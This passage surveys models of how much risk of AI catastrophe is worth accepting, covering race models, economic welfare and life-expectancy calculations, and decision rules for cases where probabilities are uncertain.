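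Thorstad uses the term "time of perils hypothesis", after a phrase of Carl Sagan's, for the hope that danger is high now but will soon drop to a low level. He asks what would have to be true for this hypothesis to support the claim that safety work has astronomical value. Suppose the risk is 20% per century and people can cut this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% per century, the cut is worth 16 centuries of human existence. If the period lasts twenty centuries, the cut is worth less than half a century.

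He finds the usual reasons for expecting such a drop weak:

- Humanity may become wiser and more united. But some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's population, so unifying the world would make safety at most twenty times as important to whoever governs, far short of what the argument needs.
- People may settle other planets. That would protect them from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks at 1 in 10,000 for the next century, and a misaligned superintelligence that had taken over Earth could probably reach Mars.
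- Richer societies may spend more on safety, as Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in an economic model in 2020. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most pessimists fear new technology, and that it assumes societies spend the right amount on safety.

A commenter in the online discussion *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggests that Aschenbrenner's result depends mainly on the assumption that safety research reduces risk exponentially and quickly, but had not checked this. If Aschenbrenner is right, Binder's claim that some gamble always beats never releasing the AI would be false. For example, if the yearly hazard were 1% now and halved every 50 years, humanity would have about a 49% chance of surviving indefinitely without AI, so an AI whose risk was stuck at 60% would never be worth releasing.

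Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every risk, because he considers the question too large for his paper. For defenders of the gamble, it is the main question. They can accept almost everything he says about wisdom, growth and space, and still conclude that only AI can end the danger. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, criticises Thorstad but agrees that humanity's long-run prospects look poor without a "real game-changer", and that reducing one particular risk would not be enough.

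Even if civilisation needs AI eventually, it may not need it now. A 20% risk of collapse per century is about 0.22% a year. If people can wait, and research lowers the AI risk by 10% a year, then under Binder's rule they should wait until the AI risk is about 2%. The 96% limit applies only if waiting would not make the AI safer.

### Why a government or company accepts more risk

The hazard considered so far threatens all of humanity. A government may also count its own conquest among the dangers of waiting, and a company may count its own bankruptcy. This is why selfish actors in Binder's model accept more AI risk than is best for everyone.

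With k at 10%, a government that treats its own destruction as equal to extinction would accept a 10% AI risk if it saw just a 1.1% yearly chance of being destroyed. Humanity as a whole, facing a yearly hazard of 0.1%, would accept a 1% risk. A company that sees a 10% yearly chance of being driven out of business would accept a 50% AI risk if it treated bankruptcy as badly as the death of everyone. Few directors would go that far, but a company that counted bankruptcy as only a twentieth as bad would still accept about 5%.

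*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a warning of this kind from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials who could not bear to lag behind a rival might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. The paper adds that a race would take time and money away from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. If so, a race would lower k as well as raise h, and both changes increase the risk at which a competitor stops waiting.

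Rivals can lead even a developer who cares only about humanity to accept more risk. In an invented example, a careful company believes that a reckless one has a 20% chance each year of releasing an AI with a 30% risk of catastrophe. Research lowers the careful company's risk by 10% a year. Waiting until its system is very safe would leave humanity exposed to the reckless company's AI, so its best choice is to release when its risk falls to about 20%. If both companies could commit to waiting, the careful one could wait until its risk was about 1%. The race accounts for nearly all of the difference, and neither company needs to believe that civilisation is collapsing.

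Binder also points out that spreading a new safety technique can increase the total danger. Suppose an AI has a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a government would accept at most 9%. A new technique lowers the risk to 8%, so the government releases the AI at once, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%. Whether the technique did harm depends on what would have happened without it. If the government would have released the AI five years later, once the risk had fallen to 9%, the technique made the release slightly safer. If the AI would have stayed unused until an international agreement was in place, the technique did harm. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive tool for exploring the same problem.

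### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

In Binder's model, each actor responds to a fixed danger. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the competitors respond to one another. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which every team values at 0.

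A team values its own success at 1. The value it places on a rival's success depends on *enmity*, which ranges from 0 (the team does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own.

Let n be the number of teams, E their enmity and m the range of possible capabilities, so that m is large when skill matters much more than cutting corners. In the simplest case nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that trims its safety slightly increases its chance of beating a rival, which is worth more if enmity is high. It also adds to the danger in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when every team's safety level is m/(nE), so the chance of disaster is

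1 − m/(nE),

or zero if m is at least nE. With m at 1 and full enmity, two teams produce a 50% chance of disaster and five teams produce 80%. Halving enmity reduces these figures to zero and 60%.

More information can make disaster more likely. If every team knows every other team's capability, the chance of disaster at full enmity is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows, so it takes almost no precautions when a rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, merging teams and favouring kinds of research in which recklessness brings little advantage.

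In this model, civilisation is not about to collapse, and one of the teams will build the AI however careful they all are. They accept a 50% chance of disaster only because they are competing with one another. With two teams, each one's chance of success would double from 25% to 50% if both took full precautions. A developer's willingness to run a high risk is therefore poor evidence that the risk is worth running for humanity, or that the developer has private reasons to think civilisation is doomed.

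The model makes the race unusually harsh, because there is one winner and one release, and the teams cannot punish cheating or stop partway. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) analyse states that can hold back a technology they already have. They find that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

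### Can fear of a shared disaster stop a race?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the threat of an enormous catastrophe need not make rivals slow down. If an AI disaster would kill both rivals whichever of them caused it, each faces that loss whether it releases first or lets the other do so. The loss cancels out when a rival compares these two options, however large it is, and only the advantage of being first is left.

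This reasoning requires each side to believe that the other will go ahead anyway, at much the same risk. Other models don't assume this. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) responds to calls that year from the heads of leading AI companies to slow frontier AI development. It models two firms that face a danger only when the more advanced one gets ahead of what safety research can handle. A disaster would end both firms' profits. In one arrangement it analyses, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), summarising work by Fudenberg and Koh on firms in this position, reports that endless racing is possible when the risk of disaster is low but not when it is high. Restraint is harder to maintain when capabilities are hidden, because a firm cannot tell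 whether its rival has paused.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a similar case for countries. It assumes that a country that races has an 85% chance of avoiding disaster, and that the loser of a safe contest still gets a share of the winner's payoff. Suppose two evenly matched countries have both paused, and breaking the pause would guarantee victory. On these assumptions, breaking it would still be a mistake if the loser's share is more than 70%. If losing means conquest, the share is far smaller, and countries are again tempted to break the pause.

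So the size of the danger restrains rivals only when one side's restraint makes the other's more likely and both can tolerate coming second. Anyone who defends racing by arguing that the rival will never stop has to show that these conditions do not hold. The existence of a race is not enough to show this, because both kinds of model predict races in some circumstances.

### Small risks accepted again and again

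Binder's rule and the race model both treat the release of AI as a single event, but companies release new models several times a year. If the industry made four releases a year, each with the 2% risk in Häggström's warning, the chance of survival would fall below 50% in under nine years.

Repeated releases turn a one-time transition risk into a state risk, which continues for as long as the releases do. Four releases a year, each with a 2% chance of catastrophe, add a risk of about 8% a year. That is higher than the 6% a year implied by a 95% chance of collapse within 50 years. A pessimist who welcomed AI to escape the risk of collapse would therefore face more than double the annual risk, at least until one of the releases produced a system capable of ending the danger.

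The calculation assumes that each release carries an independent risk. If the 2% instead reflects doubt about whether a whole method of building AI is safe, then several harmless releases are some evidence that it is, and the total risk grows more slowly. But later models are more capable, so a method that was harmless at one level of capability may not be at the next. To keep the total risk over 35 independent releases down to 2%, each could carry a risk of no more than about 1 in 1,700. No company can guarantee that total on its own if its competitors keep accepting 2% per release.

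## Models of economic welfare and life expectancy

The models discussed so far count survival as AI's only possible benefit. Most people who want advanced AI also hope for wealth and better medicine. Those benefits might justify some risk of catastrophe even if civilisation were perfectly safe without AI, so they affect how much the case for accepting risk depends on the threat of collapse. Three studies have estimated the value of these benefits. Their headline figures for the highest acceptable risk of human extinction range from 0.28% to 97%.

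### What faster growth is worth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) describes an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. A *social planner*, an imaginary decision-maker who tries to maximise everyone's total well-being, chooses when to switch it off.

Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the extra growth is worth more than a 1% chance of losing everything. With 10% growth, it remains worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones estimates that this ratio is now about six in the United States, based on a value of roughly $250,000 for a year of life and average consumption of $40,000. The ratio rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

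How quickly well-being rises with consumption depends on the *coefficient of risk aversion*, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, which economists call logarithmic utility. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times as rich but accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk to make people 57% richer. With a coefficient of 3, the planner accepts a risk of only 2%.

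The one-in-three result is sensitive to the assumed risk. If the AI were twice as dangerous, at 2% a year, using it would make sense only while a year of life was worth less than five times a year's consumption. The ratio is already six, so the planner would never switch the AI on. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

His second model is closer to the choice in the collapse argument, because the planner either takes a single risk immediately or never builds the AI. If the AI works, yearly growth rises from 2% to 10%, or consumption immediately becomes unlimited. The AI may also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest AI risk the planner would accept.

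| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Unlimited consumption is worth so little because well-being has an upper limit whenever the coefficient is above 1. With a coefficient of 2, Jones's figures imply that an average American already has six-sevenths of the maximum well-being. Unlimited wealth would add the remaining seventh, but ordinary growth would add about half of that anyway. The other half justifies a risk of one in fourteen, or 7.1%.

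Longer life adds years rather than more consumption per year, so its value isn't capped the way the value of extra consumption is. Halving the death rate justifies accepting about a 25% risk of AI catastrophe, even if growth doesn't change.

Giving more weight to the future makes the planner more cautious if AI brings only wealth. With unlimited consumption and a coefficient of 2, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because many future people would also live longer. This result assumes that the death rate would never fall without AI. If medicine or a later, safer AI could also lengthen lives, much of the gain would disappear.

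Jones adds that his planner considers the death of 10% of people as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and on their view the acceptable risks should be lower.

### Where the 0.28% comes from

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far lower figure with similar tools. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) They argue that growth can explode only if AI takes over the important decisions, because humans would decide too slowly. In their model, the economy grows by 1.75% a year without a takeover. After a takeover, it grows by 30% a year if the AI's goals match ours, and everyone dies at once if they don't.

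In the main case, the coefficient of risk aversion is 1.5 and the planner discounts future well-being by 3% a year. This planner should develop the AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below about 0.28%. One passage of the April 2026 version gives this threshold as 0.0028%, but the table of results and the later discussion give 0.28%.

The acceptable risk depends heavily on risk aversion. It rises to 45% with logarithmic utility and falls to about 1 in 87,000 with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2. Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI certain to cause extinction eventually. In the main case, the planner would accept this only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the danger kept rising as people consumed more, the planner would never develop the AI.

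They use the same model to estimate the value of safety. Even with logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and this conclusion is more robust than the 0.28% figure across a wide range of assumptions.

The acceptable risk of 0.28% depends heavily on how well off people are at the start. The model measures consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to live, and the published results imply a starting multiple of about 47,000. At that level people already enjoy 99.5% of the greatest possible well-being, so even 30% growth adds almost nothing. A year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times for Jones. If we choose the starting multiple to match his ratio and change nothing else, the acceptable risk rises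 to about 16%.

There may be good reasons to value life more highly when all of humanity is at stake. Growiec and Prettner point out that people can have children as a hedge against their own deaths, but nothing comparable protects against extinction. This supports giving survival some extra weight, though not a ratio of 430 in particular.

### Bostrom's 97%

Bostrom counts years of life, not consumption. He assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence could defeat ageing and keep everyone's yearly chance of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching the superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now increases life expectancy when

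(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

His general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. The 97% figure assumes that superintelligence would defeat ageing. If it gave people only 20 more years, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if those lives were also twice as good.

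The formula compares launching now with never launching, so it does not justify a launch at a 97% risk if waiting would make the AI safer. Bostrom's timing model resembles Binder's rule, but with ordinary death in place of extinction. In his model 2.5% of people die each year, so some would die during a delay and miss the chance of a very long life. If research lowers the AI risk by 10% a year, an immediate launch is best only when the risk is below about 19%. The best delay is about nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and nearly sixteen if it starts at 97%.

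The best wait before launching AI is longest when research reduces the risk at a moderate rate, and shorter when research is very fast or very slow. If the risk starts at 50% and halves every year, the best wait is about four years, because the AI soon becomes safe enough. If research lowers the risk by only 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that people should launch at once.

Bostrom then allows the speed of safety research to vary. He expects it to be fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system in a controlled setting and use it to help with their work. After a year or so, they would have solved the easy problems. He therefore favours rapid development followed by a pause of months or a few years before full release, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can also test the system for danger, the length of the pause should depend on the results.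 This advice only makes sense if developers can keep control of the AGI during the pause and if rivals leave them enough time for it.

Discounting lowers the break-even risk of 97% much more than risk aversion does. If people discount future years by 3% a year, most of a 1,400-year life counts for very little, and the break-even risk falls to 44%. If life after AI is also twice as good, the break-even risk rises to 72%.

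Risk aversion matters because few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom uses a coefficient of 0.26, based on research in health economics. Someone with that coefficient would toss the coin only if winning multiplied their remaining life by at least 2.6. Risk aversion alone lowers the break-even risk from 97% to 93%. Combined with the 3% discount rate and the doubled quality of life, it lowers the break-even risk to 61%.

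These averages cover people whose interests conflict. If research lowers the AI risk by 10% a year, a person with ten years left to live should want a launch once the risk falls to about 48%, but a person with sixty years left should wait until it falls to 13%. Bostrom expects the poor and the sick to favour an earlier launch too, as they have less to lose and more to gain. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst-off would make the best launch date for the whole population earlier. Jones likewise finds that people with low incomes should be more willing to accept the risk.

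### Why the answers differ so much

Most of the gap between 0.28% and 97% comes from the value of longer lives. If AI did not change the death rate, the break-even risk in Bostrom's formula would depend only on how much better life could become. If people are already six-sevenths of the way to the best possible life, as in Jones's model with a coefficient of 2, the formula gives 14%. If they are 99.5% of the way there, as Growiec and Prettner's results imply, it gives about 0.5%. Without longer lives, Bostrom's method produces figures close to those of the economists.

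The shape of the utility function determines how much better life can get. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, which is why both economic models allow risks of roughly 35 to 45% when they use it. In Bostrom's model, risk aversion applies to years of life and is much milder, so a very long life is still worth a great deal.

The models also differ over whose interests count. Bostrom counts only people now alive, all of whom will die within about a century if nothing changes. Growiec and Prettner's planner does not treat ordinary deaths as a loss, because other people replace the dead and humanity goes on consuming. Jones's planner falls between the two, valuing future generations but also gaining when fewer people die. An 80-year-old who wants to live and a planner who wants humanity to continue can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether to launch.

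### Adding a near-certain collapse

None of the three headline figures depends on civilisation collapsing. In the economists' baselines, humanity keeps getting richer at the usual rate. Bostrom mentions war and other global threats, but his 97% figure is based only on the 40 years of life that people now have left.

Growiec and Prettner note that a constant yearly risk of extinction has the same effect as a higher discount rate, so the collapse premise is easy to add. The table shows the break-even risks if, without AI, there is a 95% chance that some other disaster kills everyone within 50 years (about 6% a year), and successful AI removes this danger completely. The last column assumes, instead of extinction, a single collapse that destroys a fifth of the value of everything after it.

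| What else AI brings | No other disaster | 95% chance of extinction within 50 years | 95% chance of a collapse a fifth as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, risk aversion 1.01 | 35% | 85% | 45% |
| 10% growth, risk aversion 2 | 4.9% | 77% | 19% |
| 30% growth, risk aversion 1.5 | 0.28% | 67% | 14% |
| 1,400-year lives | 97% | 99% | 98% |

Assuming that civilisation would otherwise collapse hardly changes Bostrom's result, because at a death rate of 2.5% a year, about 71% of people now alive will be dead in 50 years even without a disaster. The threat of extinction worsens their prospects, but these were already poor compared with a life of 1,400 years.

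In the economists' models, by contrast, a gamble on AI that would otherwise be clearly rejected can become clearly worth taking if extinction is nearly certain without it. Much smaller dangers also raise the acceptable risk, from 0.28% to about 3.5% if successful AI would remove a background hazard of 0.1% a year. In that model, a slightly safer world is worth far more than explosive economic growth. The collapse argument therefore matters most to people who place a low value on extra wealth and do not count longer lives, and they need good evidence for it.

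Growiec and Prettner doubt that the danger AI could remove is large enough to justify the risk it brings. They think the risk from badly designed AI is several orders of magnitude greater than the background risk of extinction, and they warn that AI might also increase that background risk. Their comparison of the two risks is a forecast, which someone who expects collapse will reject. Their warning is a reason to doubt the table's assumption that well-behaved AI would remove the whole hazard.

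Collapse matters more in Bostrom's model if people can choose when to launch AI. If research lowers the AI risk by 10% a year, adding the 6% collapse hazard raises the risk at which people should stop waiting from 19% to 44%. Someone facing a 50% AI risk should then wait about one year instead of nine. The hazard also matters more if people discount the future by 3% a year, raising the break-even risk from 44% to 73%.

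### Objections to the life-expectancy argument

Bostrom's formula treats the AI risk as the expected share of people who die. A reader pointed out in the online discussion of his paper that, under this formula, it would be worth launching an AI that was certain to kill 97% of humanity if the other 3% lived for 1,400 years, because the average person would get 42 years instead of 40.

Risk aversion weakens this result but doesn't remove it. A planner with the coefficient of 0.26 would reject the deal, but would still accept the certain death of 92% of people in exchange for 1,400 years of life for the rest. A defender could say the deal is fair if nobody knows in advance who will survive, since everyone then gains in expectation, but that condition could easily fail. Suppose that a successful launch gave 1,400 years to one person in ten, perhaps those who could pay, and left everyone else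 with 40. Launching would still raise average life expectancy at any risk below 77%, although nine people in ten would be risking their lives without gaining any years.

A second group of objections concerns the comparison with surgery. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but a decision based on Bostrom's calculation would be made for billions of people at once. Some of them do not want to live for centuries, and many care about things that life expectancy doesn't measure, such as their children's happiness or living in a world they can understand. Bostrom accepted in the discussion that people have such preferences. He answered that concern for children favours a later launch, but that people also love their parents, who have less time to wait. His paper suggests that these two concerns roughly cancel out. This answer addresses what people want for their families, but not their right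 to refuse. His defenders can reply that a ban would also be imposed on dying people who want to take the risk.

Other readers complained that the paper treats superintelligence as almost the only way to a much longer life. Bostrom does consider a medical breakthrough without superintelligence, and finds that it could justify a much later launch. In his basic model, if ordinary medicine gave people an average of 100 more years instead of 40, they should wait until the AI risk was about 8%, not 19%. In the discussion, he agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good way to reduce what people lose by waiting, as would progress in cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later. But he thought that medical progress had been slow and that few people would choose to be frozen. The argument depends heavily on how likely a breakthrough is within the next few decades,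 which his model does not estimate.

The formula also treats death as the worst possible outcome. Several readers feared that AI could trap people in permanent servitude or suffering. If one in ten failed launches led to 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a successful launch would be good, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 88%. It would fall further if such outcomes were more likely, lasted longer or were more intense.

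The most damaging criticism of the 97% figure is Häggström's, that Bostrom leaves out future generations and living people's concern for them. Bostrom does not claim that the person-affecting view is the whole truth. He leaves the impersonal view for later work and says that his results do not by themselves support any policy. In the discussion, he argued that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. For example, they spend far more on current services than on preventing climate change, and they leave large debts to their successors.

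That may be true, but a person can care less about future generations than about the living and still care whether future generations exist. One reader suggested supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In Bostrom's basic model, with an AI risk of 50% that research lowers by 10% a year, this sacrifice would allow a wait of nearly 20 years instead of nine. The AI risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%.

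## Decisions when the probabilities are themselves in doubt

The calculations so far take the probability of collapse as given, but nobody knows it. Suppose pessimists put the chance that civilisation collapses by 2100 without AI at 95%, optimists put it at 5%, and someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the pessimists are right and an 80% chance that the optimists are. The weighted average is 23%. If collapse would be a fifth as bad as an AI catastrophe, and AI that goes well would certainly prevent it, the break-even risk of AI catastrophe is 4.6%. A convinced pessimist would accept a risk of up to 19%, and a convinced optimist up to 1%.

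So a person can take the pessimists seriously and still end up much closer to the optimists. Averaging works here because expected value changes in proportion to the collapse probability. Averaging also assumes the AI risk is the same whoever is right about collapse.

### Doubting an argument for near-certain collapse

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why an argument for an extreme probability should rarely persuade anyone to adopt that probability. The argument gives only the chance of an event if the argument is sound. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

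P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. They note that the same reasoning lowers extremely high estimates.

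Doubt about the probability of collapse matters most to people who expect AI to reduce it only slightly. If a collapse as bad as extinction is 95% likely, AI that cuts that probability by a tenth justifies accepting a risk of AI catastrophe of up to 66%. If there is a 10% chance that the case for collapse is mistaken and the true probability is 20%, the average probability of collapse falls only to 87.5%, but the break-even risk falls to 41%. A 10% chance of error is a mild assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals faced the same scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers don't warrant retraction. Forecasts of civilisational collapse have far less data behind them.

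The formula also raises very low estimates of AI risk. If a developer has an argument that the risk is 0.1%, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed and the risk is 20%, the developer should estimate the risk at about 2%. And it lowers very high estimates, including Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of near-certain extinction.

A second argument for the same conclusion reduces doubt about it if the two arguments are independent. Pessimists can point to several routes to collapse, such as climate change and war. But if their forecasts all assume that governments can't cooperate, being wrong about that would weaken every forecast.

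Doubt also makes it valuable to learn more before acting. In the opening example, suppose the AI risk is 4%, just below the break-even risk. If an intact future is worth 1, never building has an expected value of 0.954 and building at once has 0.960. Someone who could first learn whether the pessimists about collapse were right, and build only if they were, would get 0.984. That gains 0.030 over never building, five times the gain from building at once, provided that the answer arrives before the collapse.

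### Two worlds that should not be mixed

Taking the collapse probability from a pessimist and the AI risk from an optimist is a worse mistake than overconfidence. Suppose the world is either badly or well governed. If it is badly governed, collapse is 95% likely and AI has an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it is well governed, both figures are 5%. In either case, AI that goes well would halve the chance of collapse, and collapse would be half as bad as an AI catastrophe.

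| | Collapse probability | Break-even risk | AI risk | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly governed world | 95% | 31% | 80% | No |
| Well governed world | 5% | 1.3% | 5% | No |
| Mixed estimate | 95% | 31% | 5% | Yes |

Building AI is the wrong choice in both worlds, yet it appears to be the right choice under the mixed estimate. A serious person might defend any one of the numbers in the bottom row, but nobody believes that all of them are true together.

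Bach expects collapse because he thinks restraint never spreads, and that reasoning makes this mistake easy. The competitive pressure that would stop restraint from spreading also leads the teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model to cut their precautions. If Bach is right, he has a reason to expect a dangerous AI as well as a collapse. Bad government could also make AI less useful, because politicians who ignore climate scientists may ignore an AI's advice too.

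In this example, evidence of bad government counts against building AI, even though bad government makes collapse more likely. Building AI loses about 0.37 in the badly governed world and only 0.04 in the well governed one, on the scale where an intact future is worth 1.

However, the two risks need not rise together. A super-volcano would threaten even a well-governed civilisation, and AI might be easy or hard to control for technical reasons that have little to do with politics. The world could also fail to limit climate change but still handle one powerful AI safely, because the first takes decades of cooperation among nearly two hundred countries, while the second might take a few years of care by a handful of companies and governments.

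This is a good reply. In the example, where collapse is 95% likely, the gamble is worth taking only if the AI risk in the badly governed world is below 31%, not 80%. So defenders of the gamble need to show that the failures that would cause civilisation to collapse would leave AI development mostly unharmed. They would then have to explain why AI shouldn't wait, because a handful of companies and governments able to handle it carefully could probably also agree to delay it while it became safer.

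### Rules other than expected utility

The calculations so far follow the standard rule for decisions under risk, which philosophers call maximising expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) surveys its rivals, several of which suit people who dislike risk or distrust their own probabilities:

- *Risk-weighted utility*, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed, gives extra weight to bad outcomes. With two outcomes, the value of a choice is the worse outcome plus r(q) times the improvement, where q is the chance of the better outcome. A cautious person might use r(q) = q², so that a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%.
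- *Maximin* ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.
- *Γ-maximin* considers every plausible set of probabilities, works out the expected utility of each option under each set, and picks the option whose lowest figure is highest.
- The *Hurwicz criterion*, in the version for uncertain probabilities, takes a weighted average of each option's lowest and highest expected utility.

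Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, illustrates Buchak's rule with a birdwatcher, Sheila, who is choosing between two nature reserves. At the first she will certainly see 49 new species, and at the second she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Maximising expected utility means choosing the second, where she would see 50 on average, even if she would much rather be sure of seeing something. Buchak's rule allows her to choose the first.

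The table applies each rule to the opening example. The probability of collapse is either 5% or 95%, averaging 23%, while the AI risk is known exactly. AI that goes well removes all the danger of collapse.

| Rule | Highest AI risk if s = 0.2 | Highest AI risk if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 4.6% | 23% |
| Risk-weighted utility, r(q) = q² | 4.2% | 23% |
| Maximin | 0% | No verdict |
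| Γ-maximin | 19% | 95% |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | 10% | 50% |

Γ-maximin evaluates each option by its worst plausible probability, yet it accepts the most AI risk of the rules considered here. This is because it uses the worst plausible probability of collapse, 95%, for the baseline, while the AI risk is a single fixed value. If the AI risk could instead be anywhere from 1% to 30%, the rule uses 30%. It then rejects AI when s is 0.2 but still accepts it when s is 1. Distrust of probabilities therefore favours the option with the less bad worst case, and applying it only to forecasts of collapse biases the answer towards building AI.

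More permissive rules allow any option that is best under at least one plausible set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests picturing each set as a member of a committee. If s is 0.2 and the AI risk is 10%, the committee's pessimist would build and its optimist would not, so both choices are permissible and the rule gives no guidance. But the rule gives a clear answer in the case of the two worlds. Each member has to use their own collapse probability with their own AI risk, and neither would build, so the rule forbids building.

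The *precautionary principle* is a family of policies rather than a formula. In its usual form, it holds that uncertainty about a serious danger is no excuse for failing to guard against it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies a similar idea to AI: the greater the possible disaster, the less probable it has to be before people should take a warning seriously. The paper compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster before its last launch, although they had no large statistical trials to support them. It argues that rough probabilities are unavoidable when "doing nothing" is one of the options.

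If collapse is also a serious and uncertain danger, people can't use the precautionary principle only to oppose AI. The principle applies to collapse too, and it can't forbid both building AI and not building it. Some versions avoid this conflict by putting the burden of proof on whoever introduces a new danger. This gives a clear answer, but it favours the baseline from the start, which is reasonable only if the baseline is tolerable.

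### Why caution stops favouring the baseline

Risk aversion normally favours leaving things as they are, because the present state is safe and the new venture is not. On the collapse argument, the present state is not safe either. If collapse and AI catastrophe are equally bad, both choices have the same two possible outcomes, an intact future or a disaster, so cautious and reckless people should both choose whichever has the lower chance of disaster. This is why Buchak's rule and expected utility both give 23% in the right-hand column of the table.

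Risk aversion has its greatest effect when a collapse is nearly certain but fairly mild. With a 95% chance of a collapse that destroys a fifth of the future's value, the baseline almost guarantees a future worth 0.8. Expected utility then permits an AI risk of up to 19%, but Buchak's rule with r(q) = q² permits only 11%. If the collapse were instead worse than the AI disaster, risk aversion would favour building AI. For example, with a 40% chance of a collapse twice as bad as the AI disaster, expected utility permits an AI risk of up to 80%, and Buchak's rule permits any risk.

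The same point limits an argument about deciding for other people. Pettigrew imagines the leader of eight roped climbers who must either continue up a dangerous slope or turn back. Five would take the risk and three would not. He thinks she should turn back, because a decision that could seriously harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious people affected. Buchak goes further and argues that people should choose for a stranger as if that stranger had the most risk-averse attitude that is reasonable. Both principles seem to imply that AI developers should hold back. But if an avalanche were about to hit the lower slopes, turning back would not be safe for the three cautious climbers. Likewise, Pettigrew's principle protects cautious people from an AI gamble only to the extent that collapse would be less bad than AI catastrophe.

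Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* distinguishes wanting to avoid the worst outcomes from fearing that one's own actions will do no good or do harm. Someone with the second attitude, *difference-making risk aversion*, may prefer the baseline however terrible it is. In Baum's example, AGI carries a 50% risk of extinction and the baseline a 60% risk. If AGI that goes well removes the other threats, and the two risks are independent, launching it has a 30% chance of preventing extinction and a 20% chance of causing an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. Someone who gives harm twice the weight of an equal benefit would refuse to launch, even though refusing lowers humanity's chance of survival from 50% to 40%.

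Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that such a preference cannot come from pure benevolence. A benevolent person wants the world to go well, so they should not turn down an option that is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness and more likely to reach some. Difference-making risk aversion can lead someone to turn down such an option. The argument still allows a person to refuse to launch for other moral reasons, such as the view that killing is worse than letting die, or that nobody may risk other people's lives without their consent. *Better difference-making views* also describes versions of the attitude that do not treat inaction as the default.

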